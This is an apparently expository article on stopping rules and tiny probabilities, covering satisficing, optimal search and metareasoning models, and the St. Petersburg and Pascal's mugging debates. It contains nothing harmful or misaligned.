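# When to stop: deliberation, search and action when the remaining chances are tiny

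## What a stopping rule is, and why tiny probabilities make it hard

A stopping rule is a rule for when to end a search, a line of thought or a course of action. Statisticians, economists, psychologists and computer scientists study such rules because people usually stop while there is still some chance that one more look would succeed or that a danger remains.

A lost ring is a simple case. A parent takes off a ring at home in the morning and cannot find it in the evening. A toddler in the house puts things in her mouth. After an hour, the parent has searched the bedroom twice and swept the floors. Three chances now bear on whether to keep looking, and any of them may be tiny: that the ring is in the next place the parent looks, that the toddler will find it first and swallow it, and that stopping to think, for example by going over the morning step by step, would change what the parent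 does next.

One of these chances can be tiny when another is not. The parent may have almost no hope of finding the ring and still have good reason to look under the cot, for the toddler's sake. Or the ring may well be in the one remaining drawer, but further thought is useless because the parent will open that drawer anyway.

### The next look and the whole search

Even the chance of finding the thing has to be separated into two chances. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) analysed the search for a letter that an assistant files in a desk 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves somewhere else. If the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. The searcher opens them one by one and finds nothing.

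L is the starting probability that the letter is in the desk, n is the number of drawers, and i is the number already found empty. The chance of finding those i drawers empty is (n − i)/n if the letter is in the desk and 1 if it is elsewhere. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives a chance of L(n − i)/(n − iL) that the letter is in the desk and L/(n − iL) that it is in the next drawer. With L = 0.8 and n = 8, these chances start at 80 and 10 per cent. They are about 67 and 17 per cent after four empty drawers, and both are about 33 per cent after seven. So the searcher is right to become less confident that the letter is in the desk but more hopeful about the next drawer. Someone who quits once the overall chance drops below a set figure may therefore stop just as the next drawer becomes more promising.

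The same arithmetic applies to harm. Falk and colleagues borrow a scene from a Graham Greene novel in which a rich man offers six guests six Christmas crackers. Five hold a large cheque, and he says the sixth holds a bomb, which may be a hoax. Suppose the guests think the bomb is as likely to be real as not. The first to pull a cracker runs a risk of 1 in 12. After five harmless pulls, the probability that there is any bomb has fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 7, but the risk of pulling the next cracker has risen from 1 in 12 to 1 in 7, because only one is left. (Before anyone pulls, all six places in the queue carry equal risk, so a guest gains nothing by pushing to the front.) A long run without an accident is evidence that the threat was never there, but it can also leave the next step more dangerous than the first.

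### Expected utility and the cost of thinking

The standard method for weighing chances like these is expected utility, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An option with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … is worth the sum of pᵢ × u(xᵢ), where u is the value that the chooser puts on an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* includes a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, which is worth €5 if every euro counts the same. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so it keeps searching as long as searching has a higher expected utility than stopping.

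That sum includes every possible outcome, however unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of losing something worth a million units counts exactly as much as the certain loss of one unit, and it counts for more if the possible loss is larger. The parent therefore cannot dismiss the toddler's risk just because it is tiny. The parent has to estimate both the probability and the harm, then do the same for the endless other remote possibilities in the house.

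Often nobody has the figures. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, use "risk" only for choices where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, and "uncertainty" for choices where nobody can list the outcomes in advance. They point out that Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility one of its main mathematical foundations, thought that even planning a picnic lay outside his theory. Many one-in-a-million worries also seem closer to uncertainty than to risk.

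Deliberation, or thinking done in order to choose, also takes time or effort. Expected utility theory does not require any. The lecture chapter *Bounded Rationality* stresses that the theory specifies which act to choose but not how the agent should arrive at it. In one of the chapter's exercises, an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate which turn is better and then take it. If the agent's beliefs and goals already determine the better turn, calculating leads to the same turn and only adds time or effort, so it is better to simply turn.

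Real people, though, seldom know the answer already. The same chapter imagines an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts, and anybody could say the two numbers aloud, but almost nobody would win the money. This is bounded reasoning, which is reasoning with limited time, memory, computation or information. More thought can help a bounded reasoner because it can change the choice, and it helps more when more is at stake, but it can also be wasteful. Savage's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, is a person who has to bet on some remote digit of pi. To follow the theory strictly, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He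 suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

His worry is understandable, because the parent needs some idea of a calculation's result to judge whether it is worth doing, and forming that idea also takes thought.

### Simon's "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a way of stopping that avoids the calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out what the classical theory requires of someone making a choice: a definite value for every possible outcome, a consistent ranking of all of them, and, in the expected-utility version, a probability for each. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or can do, these computations in choices of any complexity.

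Simon's main illustration is a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price, so the house goes to the first buyer who offers at least that much. Simon borrowed a term from psychology and called this price the seller's aspiration level, the standard an option must reach for the chooser to accept it. He did not name the procedure as a whole until a second paper in 1956, which described how a very simple organism could use such a procedure to stay alive. There he called it satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best.

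The level rises when acceptable options are easy to find. It falls when they are hard to find, until some option meets it and the search ends. A stubborn searcher may instead keep the level fixed and widen the range of options. Artinger and colleagues reduce the basic model to three steps: set a level; search until an option meets it; if none does within a fixed period, adjust the level and resume.

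No step in that procedure uses a probability. In an appendix, Simon did derive the acceptance price that maximises the expected sale price, but a seller would need almost complete knowledge of future offers to use it. He thought the ordinary seller starts high, watches the offers that come in and adjusts, "without ever making probability calculations". In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) said the cruder method is preferable because a maximiser would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search, in a situation already too complicated for that kind of reasoning. He allowed that levels which adapt to experience might lead to the same choices as optimal search in the long run.

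A person can use an aspiration level to decide when to stop thinking as well as when to stop looking, since working out the consequences of known options is also a kind of search. Simon's example was chess, where he estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight for each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked for a clearly winning line rather than the best one in two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. A player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move would also have won.

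In Simon's formal version, an option passes only if *all* of its possible outcomes are satisfactory. The test doesn't use probabilities, so a one-in-a-million disaster disqualifies an option if the chooser counts it among the possible outcomes, and otherwise has no effect. Remote good fortune never counts. A seller with a $15,000 offer in hand for a house sells, even though the next caller might conceivably offer a million dollars. The result therefore depends heavily on which outcomes the chooser lists as possible, and the 1955 model has no step for removing an outcome because it is improbable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wanted something like this, a principled way to separate serious possibilities from wildly implausible ones that logic alone cannot exclude.

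### Limited reasoning or values

Suppose the parent gives up the search and goes to bed when the chance that the toddler will find the ring and choke on it has fallen to one in a million. There are two quite different explanations of why the parent can stop searching.

The parent may ignore the chance because it is one of countless remote dangers, and assessing them all would take all night. On this account, the parent cares about the danger in proportion to its size, and would act on it if assessing it took no time or effort and the assessment called for action. Alternatively, the parent may know the probability and have plenty of time, yet still give so small a chance no weight, even if the outcome would be dreadful. Ignoring the chance is then part of what the parent wants, or of how the parent's wants respond to risk, rather than a result of limited reasoning.

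The two parents look the same from outside, but they should behave differently when the effort of thinking changes. If a reliable adviser supplies the whole calculation, and it favours another ten minutes with a torch, the parent who was saving effort gets up, while the parent who gives the chance no weight stays in bed.

Simon mostly attributed satisficing to people's limits. In 1957 he described people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". His 1955 paper is less clear-cut. He foresaw the objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, and gave more than one reply. One was that the seller may never have both offers at once, in which case the simple split between acceptable and unacceptable suits the situation and doesn't show how much the seller would like the extra money. Another was that the split may roughly match what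 the seller values, because beyond a certain point more money adds little. This second reply bases the stopping point on the seller's values, but it concerns indifference to a larger gain, not to a smaller probability, and a person could easily have one without the other.

A closer parallel is the dispute over probability weighting, which means choosing as if a stated probability were higher or lower than it is. On the traditional reading, people who do this are mistaken about the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival reading, on which they understand the odds but prefer to act as if they were different. The line between the two explanations isn't always sharp, since an agent can come to value habits and settled plans partly because they save thinking.

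If people ignore tiny chances only because reasoning takes time and effort, a machine that can do a lot of computation quickly has less reason to ignore them, and might keep checking long after a person would have stopped. But if people ignore them because of their values, a faster thinker with the same values would still ignore them, and a designer who wanted a machine to stop where people do would have to give it similar values.

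Researchers use mathematical models to work out when another look or another thought stops being worthwhile, and philosophers argue over whether a consistent agent may ignore small probabilities at all. Laboratory experiments record when people stop and which small chances they disregard. Doctors, engineers and regulators have had to write down their own cut-offs. Researchers have also formally analysed artificial agents designed to stop at "good enough", and tested when current AI models stop thinking or acting.

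## Mathematical models of when to stop searching or thinking

In some markets, a maximiser would sell a house the way Simon's satisficer does, to the first buyer who meets a set price. A short calculation gives that price. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and each new offer costs the seller 2 in time and trouble. Old offers stay open, and the seller knows all of this.

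Let r be the best offer so far. The next offer beats it with probability (100 − r)/100, by an average of (100 − r)/2 when it does, so the expected gain from one more look is (100 − r)²/200. A seller holding an offer of 70 expects to gain 4.5 and should pay 2 to see another, while one holding 90 expects to gain only 0.5 and should sell. The expected gain equals the cost of 2 when (100 − r)²/200 = 2, which gives r = 80.

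The best rule, then, is to take the first offer of 80 or more. On average, the seller sees five offers before selling, sells for 90 and spends 10 on looking, which leaves 80. The lowest acceptable offer rises to 90 if each offer costs 0.5 to find and to 98 if it costs 0.02, but no seller who pays to look should hold out for 100.

An observer couldn't easily tell this seller from a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80. After a run of poor offers, though, Simon's seller treats them as evidence about the market and lowers the level, while the maximiser, who already knew the odds, attributes them to bad luck and stays at 80. A seller who accepts exactly 80 gives up a one-in-five chance of a better next offer, not because that chance is tiny but because the improvement would probably be small.

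The same kind of threshold can govern thinking. *Thinking Ahead* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) models an investor who can invest at once or first think through the choices that may come up later. Thinking first delays the returns but saves time when those choices arrive. Often the investor does best to think through some of the possible futures and, if the project looks appreciably better than expected, to invest without considering the rest. The aspiration level in this model comes from solving a stopping problem, just as the 80 does, which addresses critics' complaint that satisficing didn't explain where the aspiration level came from.

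### Looking for something that may not be there

Unlike the seller, who knows that good offers exist, a parent searching the bedroom for a lost ring doesn't know whether it is there, and each failed look makes this less likely to be the right room. Suppose the ring has a 50% chance of being in the bedroom at first, and each look has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. After n failed looks, Bayes' rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + 2ⁿ) that the ring is in the bedroom, so the next look succeeds with probability 0.5/(1 + 2ⁿ).

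Whether that look is worth taking depends on how much the parent values the ring. The prize in the table is that value measured in looks, so a prize of 1,000 means the parent would accept the effort of 1,000 looks in exchange for the ring.

| Failed looks so far | Chance that the next look finds the ring | Expected gain if the prize is 1,000 looks | Expected gain if the prize is 1,000,000 looks |
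|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4 | 250 | 250,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 514 | 1.95 | 1,946 |
| 9 | 1 in 1,026 | 0.97 | 975 |
| 18 | 1 in 524,290 | 0.002 | 1.91 |
| 19 | 1 in 1,048,578 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

Each look costs 1, so the parent with the smaller prize should stop after 9 failures and the parent with the larger prize after 19. The first gives up when the chance is about one in a thousand and the second when it is about one in a million, but both follow the same rule of comparing the chance multiplied by the prize with the cost of a look. If the ring matters mainly because a toddler might swallow it, the prize includes the harm that finding it would prevent.

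The thousandfold larger prize justifies only ten extra looks, because each failure roughly halves the chance and so each doubling of the prize adds about one look. A parent who misjudges the stakes by a factor of two will stop about one look too early or too late. Misjudging the thoroughness of each look causes a much larger error. If each look has only a one-in-ten chance of finding a ring that is there, the parent with the smaller prize should carry on until the 44th failure instead of the ninth.

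### Gathering evidence until it is strong enough

Often the searcher wants to know which of two hypotheses is true. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop gathering evidence on such a question. In his sequential probability ratio test, the tester divides the probability of the observations so far under the first hypothesis by their probability under the second. If the ratio rises above an upper limit, the tester accepts the first hypothesis, and if it falls below a lower limit, the second. In between, the tester takes another observation. A tester who will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of error under either hypothesis sets the limits at about 19 and 1/19.

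In *Selecting Computations* (2014), Hay, Russell and colleagues adapt this idea to an agent that thinks by running simulations. The agent must choose between two actions. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers these equally likely. Each simulated success of the second action doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If a real success is worth 1 point and each simulation takes away 0.006 points, the agent should simulate until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. The odds are then four to one, so the agent acts with a one-in-five chance of being wrong about the second action.

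This takes 3.6 simulations on average. But two results in a row cancel each other with probability 4/9, which puts the agent back where it started, so about one run in 58 is still undecided after ten simulations and about one in 3,300 after twenty. An agent in that position should simulate again, as it should have at the beginning, because the time it has already spent doesn't affect what the next simulation is worth.

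Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, point out that two agents who sensibly stop at a fixed strength of evidence can end up disagreeing more than they did at the start, even when they receive the same evidence in the same order. Each agent guesses a hidden fact from a series of signals, and each signal takes a little effort to process. After enough signals, the effort of processing another outweighs its expected benefit, so the agent ignores the rest. If the two agents start with slightly different opinions, the early evidence may satisfy one of them, who stops there, while the other reads on, meets stronger evidence for the opposite view and adopts it.

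### What one more thought is worth

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this reasoning to each step of a computer's search. The game-playing program in their *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* estimates how much each further step would improve its choice of move and takes the most valuable step first. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the general definition that grew out of this work. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the thinking involved. The agent should stop when no available computation has a positive value.

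If an agent will think only once more before acting, the value of that thought is the expected value of the action that will look best afterwards, minus the value of the action that looks best now, minus the value of the time and other resources the thought uses. When no possible result could change the agent's choice, the first two terms are equal, so the thought has negative value even if it is informative.

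Information can also be valuable purely because it saves thought. Halpern and Pass describe a safe with a 40-digit binary combination, which holds a secret worth $1,000,000. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. A person with time to try 2²⁰ of them, about a million, has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents before counting the effort. If somebody revealed the first 20 digits, the same number of attempts would be certain to succeed, even though the digits contain no information about the secret. When a chance is tiny only because the search is inefficient, a better method can be worth far more than additional effort.

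Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out the ideal time to halt a computation whose answer improves smoothly. They have in mind cases such as a doctor who must choose a treatment while the patient's condition worsens. Suppose that after t seconds the answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt), where 1 is the value of a perfect answer and k measures how fast the answer improves, and that each second of delay subtracts c from that value. The marginal gain, ke^(−kt), shrinks with time, and the agent should halt when it falls to c, which happens at t* = ln(k/c)/k.

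With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the ideal time is 9.16 seconds and the result is worth 0.23 after subtracting the loss from delay. If the rate of loss doubles to c = 0.08, the ideal time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. When the agent stops, the answer falls short of perfect by c/k, which is 40 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. If c is as large as k, the agent shouldn't think at all. In an emergency, stopping this early is the best the agent can do, though it might seem careless to someone who sees only the unfinished answer.

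Thinking rarely improves an answer this smoothly, since what an agent should think about next depends on what it has just found. Hay and colleagues therefore treat deliberation as a sequence of choices. Knowing the results of its computations so far, the agent can either run another, which subtracts c from the value of the outcome, or stop and take the action with the highest expected value. They prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For example, if perfect information would raise the decision's expected value by 50c, an optimal agent performs at most 50 computations on average.

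On a particular occasion the agent may perform many more, as the run of cancelling simulations shows. But some problems have a firm limit. Hay and colleagues show that an agent comparing an action of known value with one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 should run at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. If c is 0.001, the limit is 247.

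### Why looking only one step ahead stops too soon

Working out every possible sequence of future thoughts is laborious, so designers often use a myopic rule, under which the agent treats the next look or thought as if it were the last. The seller's calculation at the start of this section used this rule, as did the parent's, and in both cases it gives the best possible result. The seller's best offer can only go up, so once another look isn't worth its cost, it never will be again. The same is true for the parent, because the chance of finding the ring can only go down. Hay and colleagues prove more generally that if the myopic rule would stop the agent now and in every situation it could later reach, stopping now is optimal.

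They also prove that the myopic rule never makes an agent think for too long, so it can err only by stopping too soon. The rule tells the agent to keep thinking only if one more thought followed by a decision is better than deciding now, and in that case deciding now can't be the best plan.

The desk that Falk and colleagues described, where the first of eight drawers holds the letter with probability 0.1, shows how this happens. If the letter is worth nine openings, opening one drawer has an expected gain of 0.9 openings, which is less than the one opening it takes, so a myopic searcher never starts. But a searcher who plans to go through the whole desk finds the letter 80 per cent of the time and opens 5.2 drawers on average, for an expected net gain of 7.2 − 5.2 = 2 openings. The early drawers are worth opening mainly because finding them empty raises the probability that the next one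 holds the letter.

The difficulty with thinking is usually that several results must point the same way before an agent changes its mind. Callaway and colleagues test this with an agent that has to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price will go up or down. It earns 1 for a correct prediction and loses 1 for a wrong one. Before predicting, it can pay for up to 29 pieces of evidence. Its belief is a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which gives "up" a probability of α/(α + β). Each piece of evidence adds 1 to α or to β.

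An agent that starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), reaches Beta(3,1) if the first two pieces of evidence both favour "up". It then gives "up" a probability of 3/4, for an expected score of 0.5. One more piece of evidence will move it to Beta(4,1) or Beta(3,2), and it will predict "up" either way. The expected benefit of that evidence is therefore exactly zero, and a myopic agent stops however small the penalty for continuing. Two pieces of evidence against "up" would only bring the agent to a tie at Beta(3,3), and a third would reverse its prediction.

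An agent that looks further ahead can plan to buy one piece of evidence, a second only if the first is contrary, and a third only if the second is also contrary. The chance that the first two are both contrary, which produces a tie, is one in ten. The third piece then breaks the tie and raises the expected score from 0 to 1/7, so the plan gains about 0.014 on average. The agent buys 1.35 pieces on average, so the plan pays off at any price below about 0.0106 a piece.

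Callaway and colleagues tested penalties of 0.001 and above for each piece of evidence. The task was small enough for them to calculate the best policy exactly and use it as a benchmark. They also trained a new method, which estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mix of the myopic value and the value of perfect information, and learns the weights from experience. The learned policy scored at most about 5 per cent below the optimum. It beat the myopic rule by between 7 and 36 per cent at every penalty where the optimal agent would gather more than one piece of evidence.

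In the other tests, too much thinking lowered scores far more than too little. When the agent had to choose among two to five options, the optimal policy scored 0.66 on average after a deduction for thinking, the learned policy 0.65, and the myopic rule, which stops early, 0.60. An agent that always thought for as long as it could scored 0.20. On a planning task with many steps, the myopic rule scored 0.31 per step, while thinking for as long as possible scored −1.74 because the deductions exceeded what the decisions earned.

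When an agent is trying to rule out a danger, the myopic error is to take precautions without checking whether they are needed. In another of Callaway and colleagues' examples, an emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. An evacuation costs 1 and leaving a badly hit city occupied costs 20, so the manager should evacuate if the chance of serious damage is above 5 per cent. The starting estimate is 10 per cent. One reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 5 per cent, where cancelling the evacuation is no better than going ahead, and a second lowers it to about 3 per cent. A myopic manager therefore sees no benefit in running the first simulation and evacuates every city.

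The myopic rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald concluded that its one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but their program for the board game Othello used the rule and soundly beat a program with a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions.

### Deciding how long to decide

All these calculations take effort too, and so does choosing which calculation to do. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The person could think about the amount in several ways, some slower than others, and so must also choose a way to think. That choice can itself be made in several ways, and so on without end. An economist who assumes that people choose amounts imperfectly because thinking takes effort, but choose their way of thinking perfectly, seems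 to have no good reason for treating the two choices differently.

The best-known formal reply is the economist Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). In its example, an agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent knows the terms but not which amount the bet will pay. It could guess, try to compute the answer, or look for a better algorithm in a book. Each new option adds uncertainty about how well it works, which leads to more options for resolving that uncertainty.

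Lipman asks whether the list is ever complete, meaning that it includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the items on it. He proves that it always is if the process of adding options goes on long enough, which may mean continuing past every finite level into the "transfinite" steps that mathematicians define beyond 1, 2, 3 and so on. The economist, not the agent, works through these levels to build a full description of the agent's situation. Once that description exists, the agent takes the option that looks best to it.

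Lipman's proof is a good answer to Savage's suspicion of a paradox, but it is much less help to someone who wants to know when to stop, because the choice that looks best to the agent may be a bad mistake. Lipman acknowledges that an agent's perceptions can be entirely inaccurate.

Thorstad also objects that with each added level the problem looks less like anything a limited agent faces, because each level is harder to solve than the one before and soon adds very little. He further objects to the idea, often combined with proofs like Lipman's, that an action is rational whenever a rational procedure produced it. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, which is wrong. A sensible policy about when to check quick answers must let some wrong ones through,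 since checking everything would take too long, but that doesn't make ten cents a good answer. Similarly, a parent with an excellent rule for ending searches will sometimes stop one look too early.

A related proof has a worse problem, because its solution exists only for an agent that ignores all evidence. Thorstad reports that the economist Philippe Mongin found a solution to one version of the regress only if the agent's procedure leads to the same action whatever the world is like.

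Other replies stop the regress at a low level. In a 1988 model, the economist John Conlisk treats thinking as drawing a series of rough estimates of the best decision. Each draw takes time and improves the overall estimate, so the person can trade accuracy against delay without an endless series of further decisions. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud build on this approach and find that the right amount of planning depends on how many future decisions there are to think about. An investor who faces one or very few should plan everything, and one who faces a moderate number should think step by step. When there are too many, the investor should act immediately on a best guess and leave each problem until it comes up. They propose this as a way out of the regress, since an overwhelmed person can guess. The policy is sensible, but someone still has to judge that the problem is overwhelming, and in their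 model that judgement comes from solving the kind of stopping problem the person wanted to avoid.

Horvitz and Breese account for the time spent working out when to halt by adding a fixed amount of time to the total. In their example it is a hundredth of a second, against nine seconds of useful computation, because the agent only has to put two numbers into a formula that was derived once, beforehand. Callaway and colleagues also do work beforehand, by training their policy. In the tornado example, with 24 hours to decide and simulations that take between 15 minutes and 16 hours each, the trained policy needs one to three thousandths of a second to choose the next simulation. Even on a much more cautious estimate of that time, the manager can run at most one fewer simulation, and still makes better decisions than by dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

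So the regress is a minor problem when an agent faces the same sort of decision many times and its designers can do the hard thinking beforehand, but a bigger one when the situation is new and the agent has no experience from which to estimate what another hour of thought would bring.

### How hard it is to compute the best rule

Even an agent that knows exactly how useful each computation would be may be unable to work out how best to divide its time. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, begin with a newspaper company that has to plan delivery routes in three cities overnight. It knows how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six, it should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4, so the extra hour changes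 the best use of the first five.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this allocation problem is NP-complete. No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast as they grow, and a fast method for one would yield fast methods for all the others. This problem becomes easy if each further hour in a city helps less than the one before. Such diminishing returns also make the myopic rule optimal. Deciding when to stop is hard when an agent must think for a long time before anything useful comes of it.

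In their second problem, the results of thinking are uncertain. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper and has time for only some of the available tests. Choosing the first test well is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, even if each test takes one step and each site is worth −1, 0 or 1.

In the third, a robot comes to a gap in the floor. The gap may be a staircase, which it could climb down, a hole, which it could jump over, or a canyon. Any mistake destroys the robot, which the example values at minus infinity. The robot can ask a few questions first, such as whether it hears a dropped object land. Choosing the questions well is PSPACE-hard, a still more demanding class that includes finding the best strategy in many games. Because the loss is infinite, no chance of error is small enough to accept, so the robot walks away unless it is completely certain.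 With any finite loss, it would take the risk at some level of confidence short of certainty.

Results like these concern the worst case. Many real problems are easier than the hardest ones of their type, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Conitzer and Sandholm say their proofs are not meant as an argument against reasoning about when to think.

More recent work has found similar difficulty in turning evidence into probabilities, which the models above assume an agent can do. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that knows exactly how its evidence was produced, as an investor may know how a company's accounts become a published report. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method always finds the best action from such evidence, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even if there are only two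 possible signals.

If the agent must do well after every possible signal, settling for a roughly good action doesn't make the problem easier. No fast deterministic method can guarantee a better result than the agent could get by ignoring the evidence. If the agent may do badly on a small share of signals, and the number of possible signals is limited, it can quickly get close to the best result by simulating the process many times. Liu's result suggests that much of the difficulty comes from having to get rare and awkward cases right, so an agent that accepts poor results in a few of them saves an enormous amount of computation.

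### Goals that pay all or nothing

Many people have to decide whether to give up on a goal where partial success is worth nothing, such as winning a large research grant. *Make-or-Break* (Analytis, Wu and Gelastopoulos, 2019) models a person with 10 units of time who can work towards such a goal or do safe work at a steady wage. The goal pays 1,000 if the person's progress reaches 50 before time runs out, and nothing otherwise. Safe work for the whole period pays 500. In each unit of time spent on the goal, progress grows by the person's skill plus random variation, so a person with a skill of 5 would just reach 50 on average.

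If the person had to commit at the outset, a small difference in skill could change the best choice from no effort to complete dedication. But the person can watch how the work is going and quit. The best policy is to start with the risky goal, if it is worth attempting at all, and switch permanently to safe work when progress falls below a giving-up threshold, which depends on how much time remains.

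Some very unlikely goals are worth starting if people can quit. With a skill of 4 and moderate uncertainty, only 3.3 per cent of simulated people who follow the optimal policy reach the goal. Trying is still worthwhile, because an unexpectedly good start can make success realistic, and those who start badly leave early and earn most of the safe wage. People who refuse to quit succeed about 27 per cent of the time, but they earn less on average because those who fail get nothing.

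Finding the threshold requires reasoning backwards from the end. To know whether to quit now, the person needs to know what every level of progress would be worth a moment later, which depends on the moment after that. With 100 moments and 100 possible levels of progress, this takes about a million calculations. Analytis and colleagues conclude that people cannot work out the optimal policy, and they cite experiments in which people fail to reason backwards even over a few steps. Their claim that the calculation is also demanding for machines is much less convincing, because an ordinary computer does a million simple sums in a fraction of a second.

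The optimal policy is compared with three simpler ones. A myopic person asks at every moment whether the goal would still be worth pursuing if this were the last chance to decide. A person who plays to win never gives up after starting. A third person considers quitting only at four fixed times and applies the myopic test at each.

The myopic policy does poorly when the goal is only just worth attempting. With a skill of 5 and moderate uncertainty, only 3.1 per cent of the myopic people succeed, compared with about half of those who follow the optimal policy. The first small setback is enough to make them quit, because they ignore that they could wait for better news and quit later. More random variation makes this worse because it produces more meaningless setbacks and raises the value of waiting to see what happens.

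People who check only four times mostly do better than those who check constantly, even though they use the same test and do less work, because a bad spell has time to pass between checks. They also earn slightly more than people who play to win, and come closer to the optimum. Playing to win works well for people of moderate or high skill, particularly when progress is very uncertain, and a single myopic test at the beginning keeps those with little chance from starting. After that test, people who play to win earn more than constant checkers in every case Analytis and colleagues examined where the goal looked worth starting.

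## Formal arguments for and against ignoring tiny probabilities

In the models of the previous section, a larger prize justifies continuing to search at a smaller chance of success. If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, no chance is too small to matter. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and some defend a discounting threshold, a probability below which the chooser treats a possibility as if it had probability zero.

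### The St. Petersburg game and the first thresholds

The debate began with a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The chance of winning $2 is 1/2, the chance of winning $4 is 1/4, and so on. Each possible prize adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value, and there is no largest prize, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any sum to play once, even though three games in four pay $4 or less.

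The French naturalist Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, with prizes half the standard size. The average prize was 4.91 écus and the largest was 256 écus (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*).

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot, so the giant prizes are worth less than they seem. But the prize could be something that doesn't lose value as you get more of it, perhaps extra days of life, or it could grow fast enough to make up the difference. Nicolaus instead proposed that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*).

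He didn't say how improbable. The table lists some thresholds suggested later and, for each, the value of one St. Petersburg game to a person who ignores every prize less likely than that.

| Threshold | Who suggested it | Basis | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, which he doesn't fear | $13 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | The difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37 | $17 |
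| 1 in 10⁶ | Borel | Negligible on the human scale | $19 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | Borel | Negligible on the scale of the Earth | $49 |
| Between 1 in 2⁵⁰ and 1 in 2⁵¹ | Monton | A fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row | $50 |
| 1 in 10⁵⁰ | Borel | Negligible on the scale of the cosmos | $166 |

The choice of threshold matters little in this game, because halving it adds only about a dollar. It matters much more elsewhere, and the arguments for the proposed figures are not strong. Buffon and Condorcet point to risks that people do disregard, but someone who disregards a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today may still buy insurance against the same daily risk over a year, which adds up to about 3.6 per cent.

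The mathematician Émile Borel wanted to connect probability theory with the observable world, as Shafer (2006) explains in *From Cournot’s Principle to Market Efficiency*. He did so with the principle that an event will not happen if it is sufficiently improbable and has been singled out in advance. This is a rule for drawing conclusions from a theory, and it doesn't show that a person with a great deal at stake may act as if the event were impossible.

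### Pascal's mugging

The best-known modern case is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly false. But if he gives the promise any chance of being kept, and there is no limit to the value of happy days, the stranger can raise the offer until paying has the higher expected utility.

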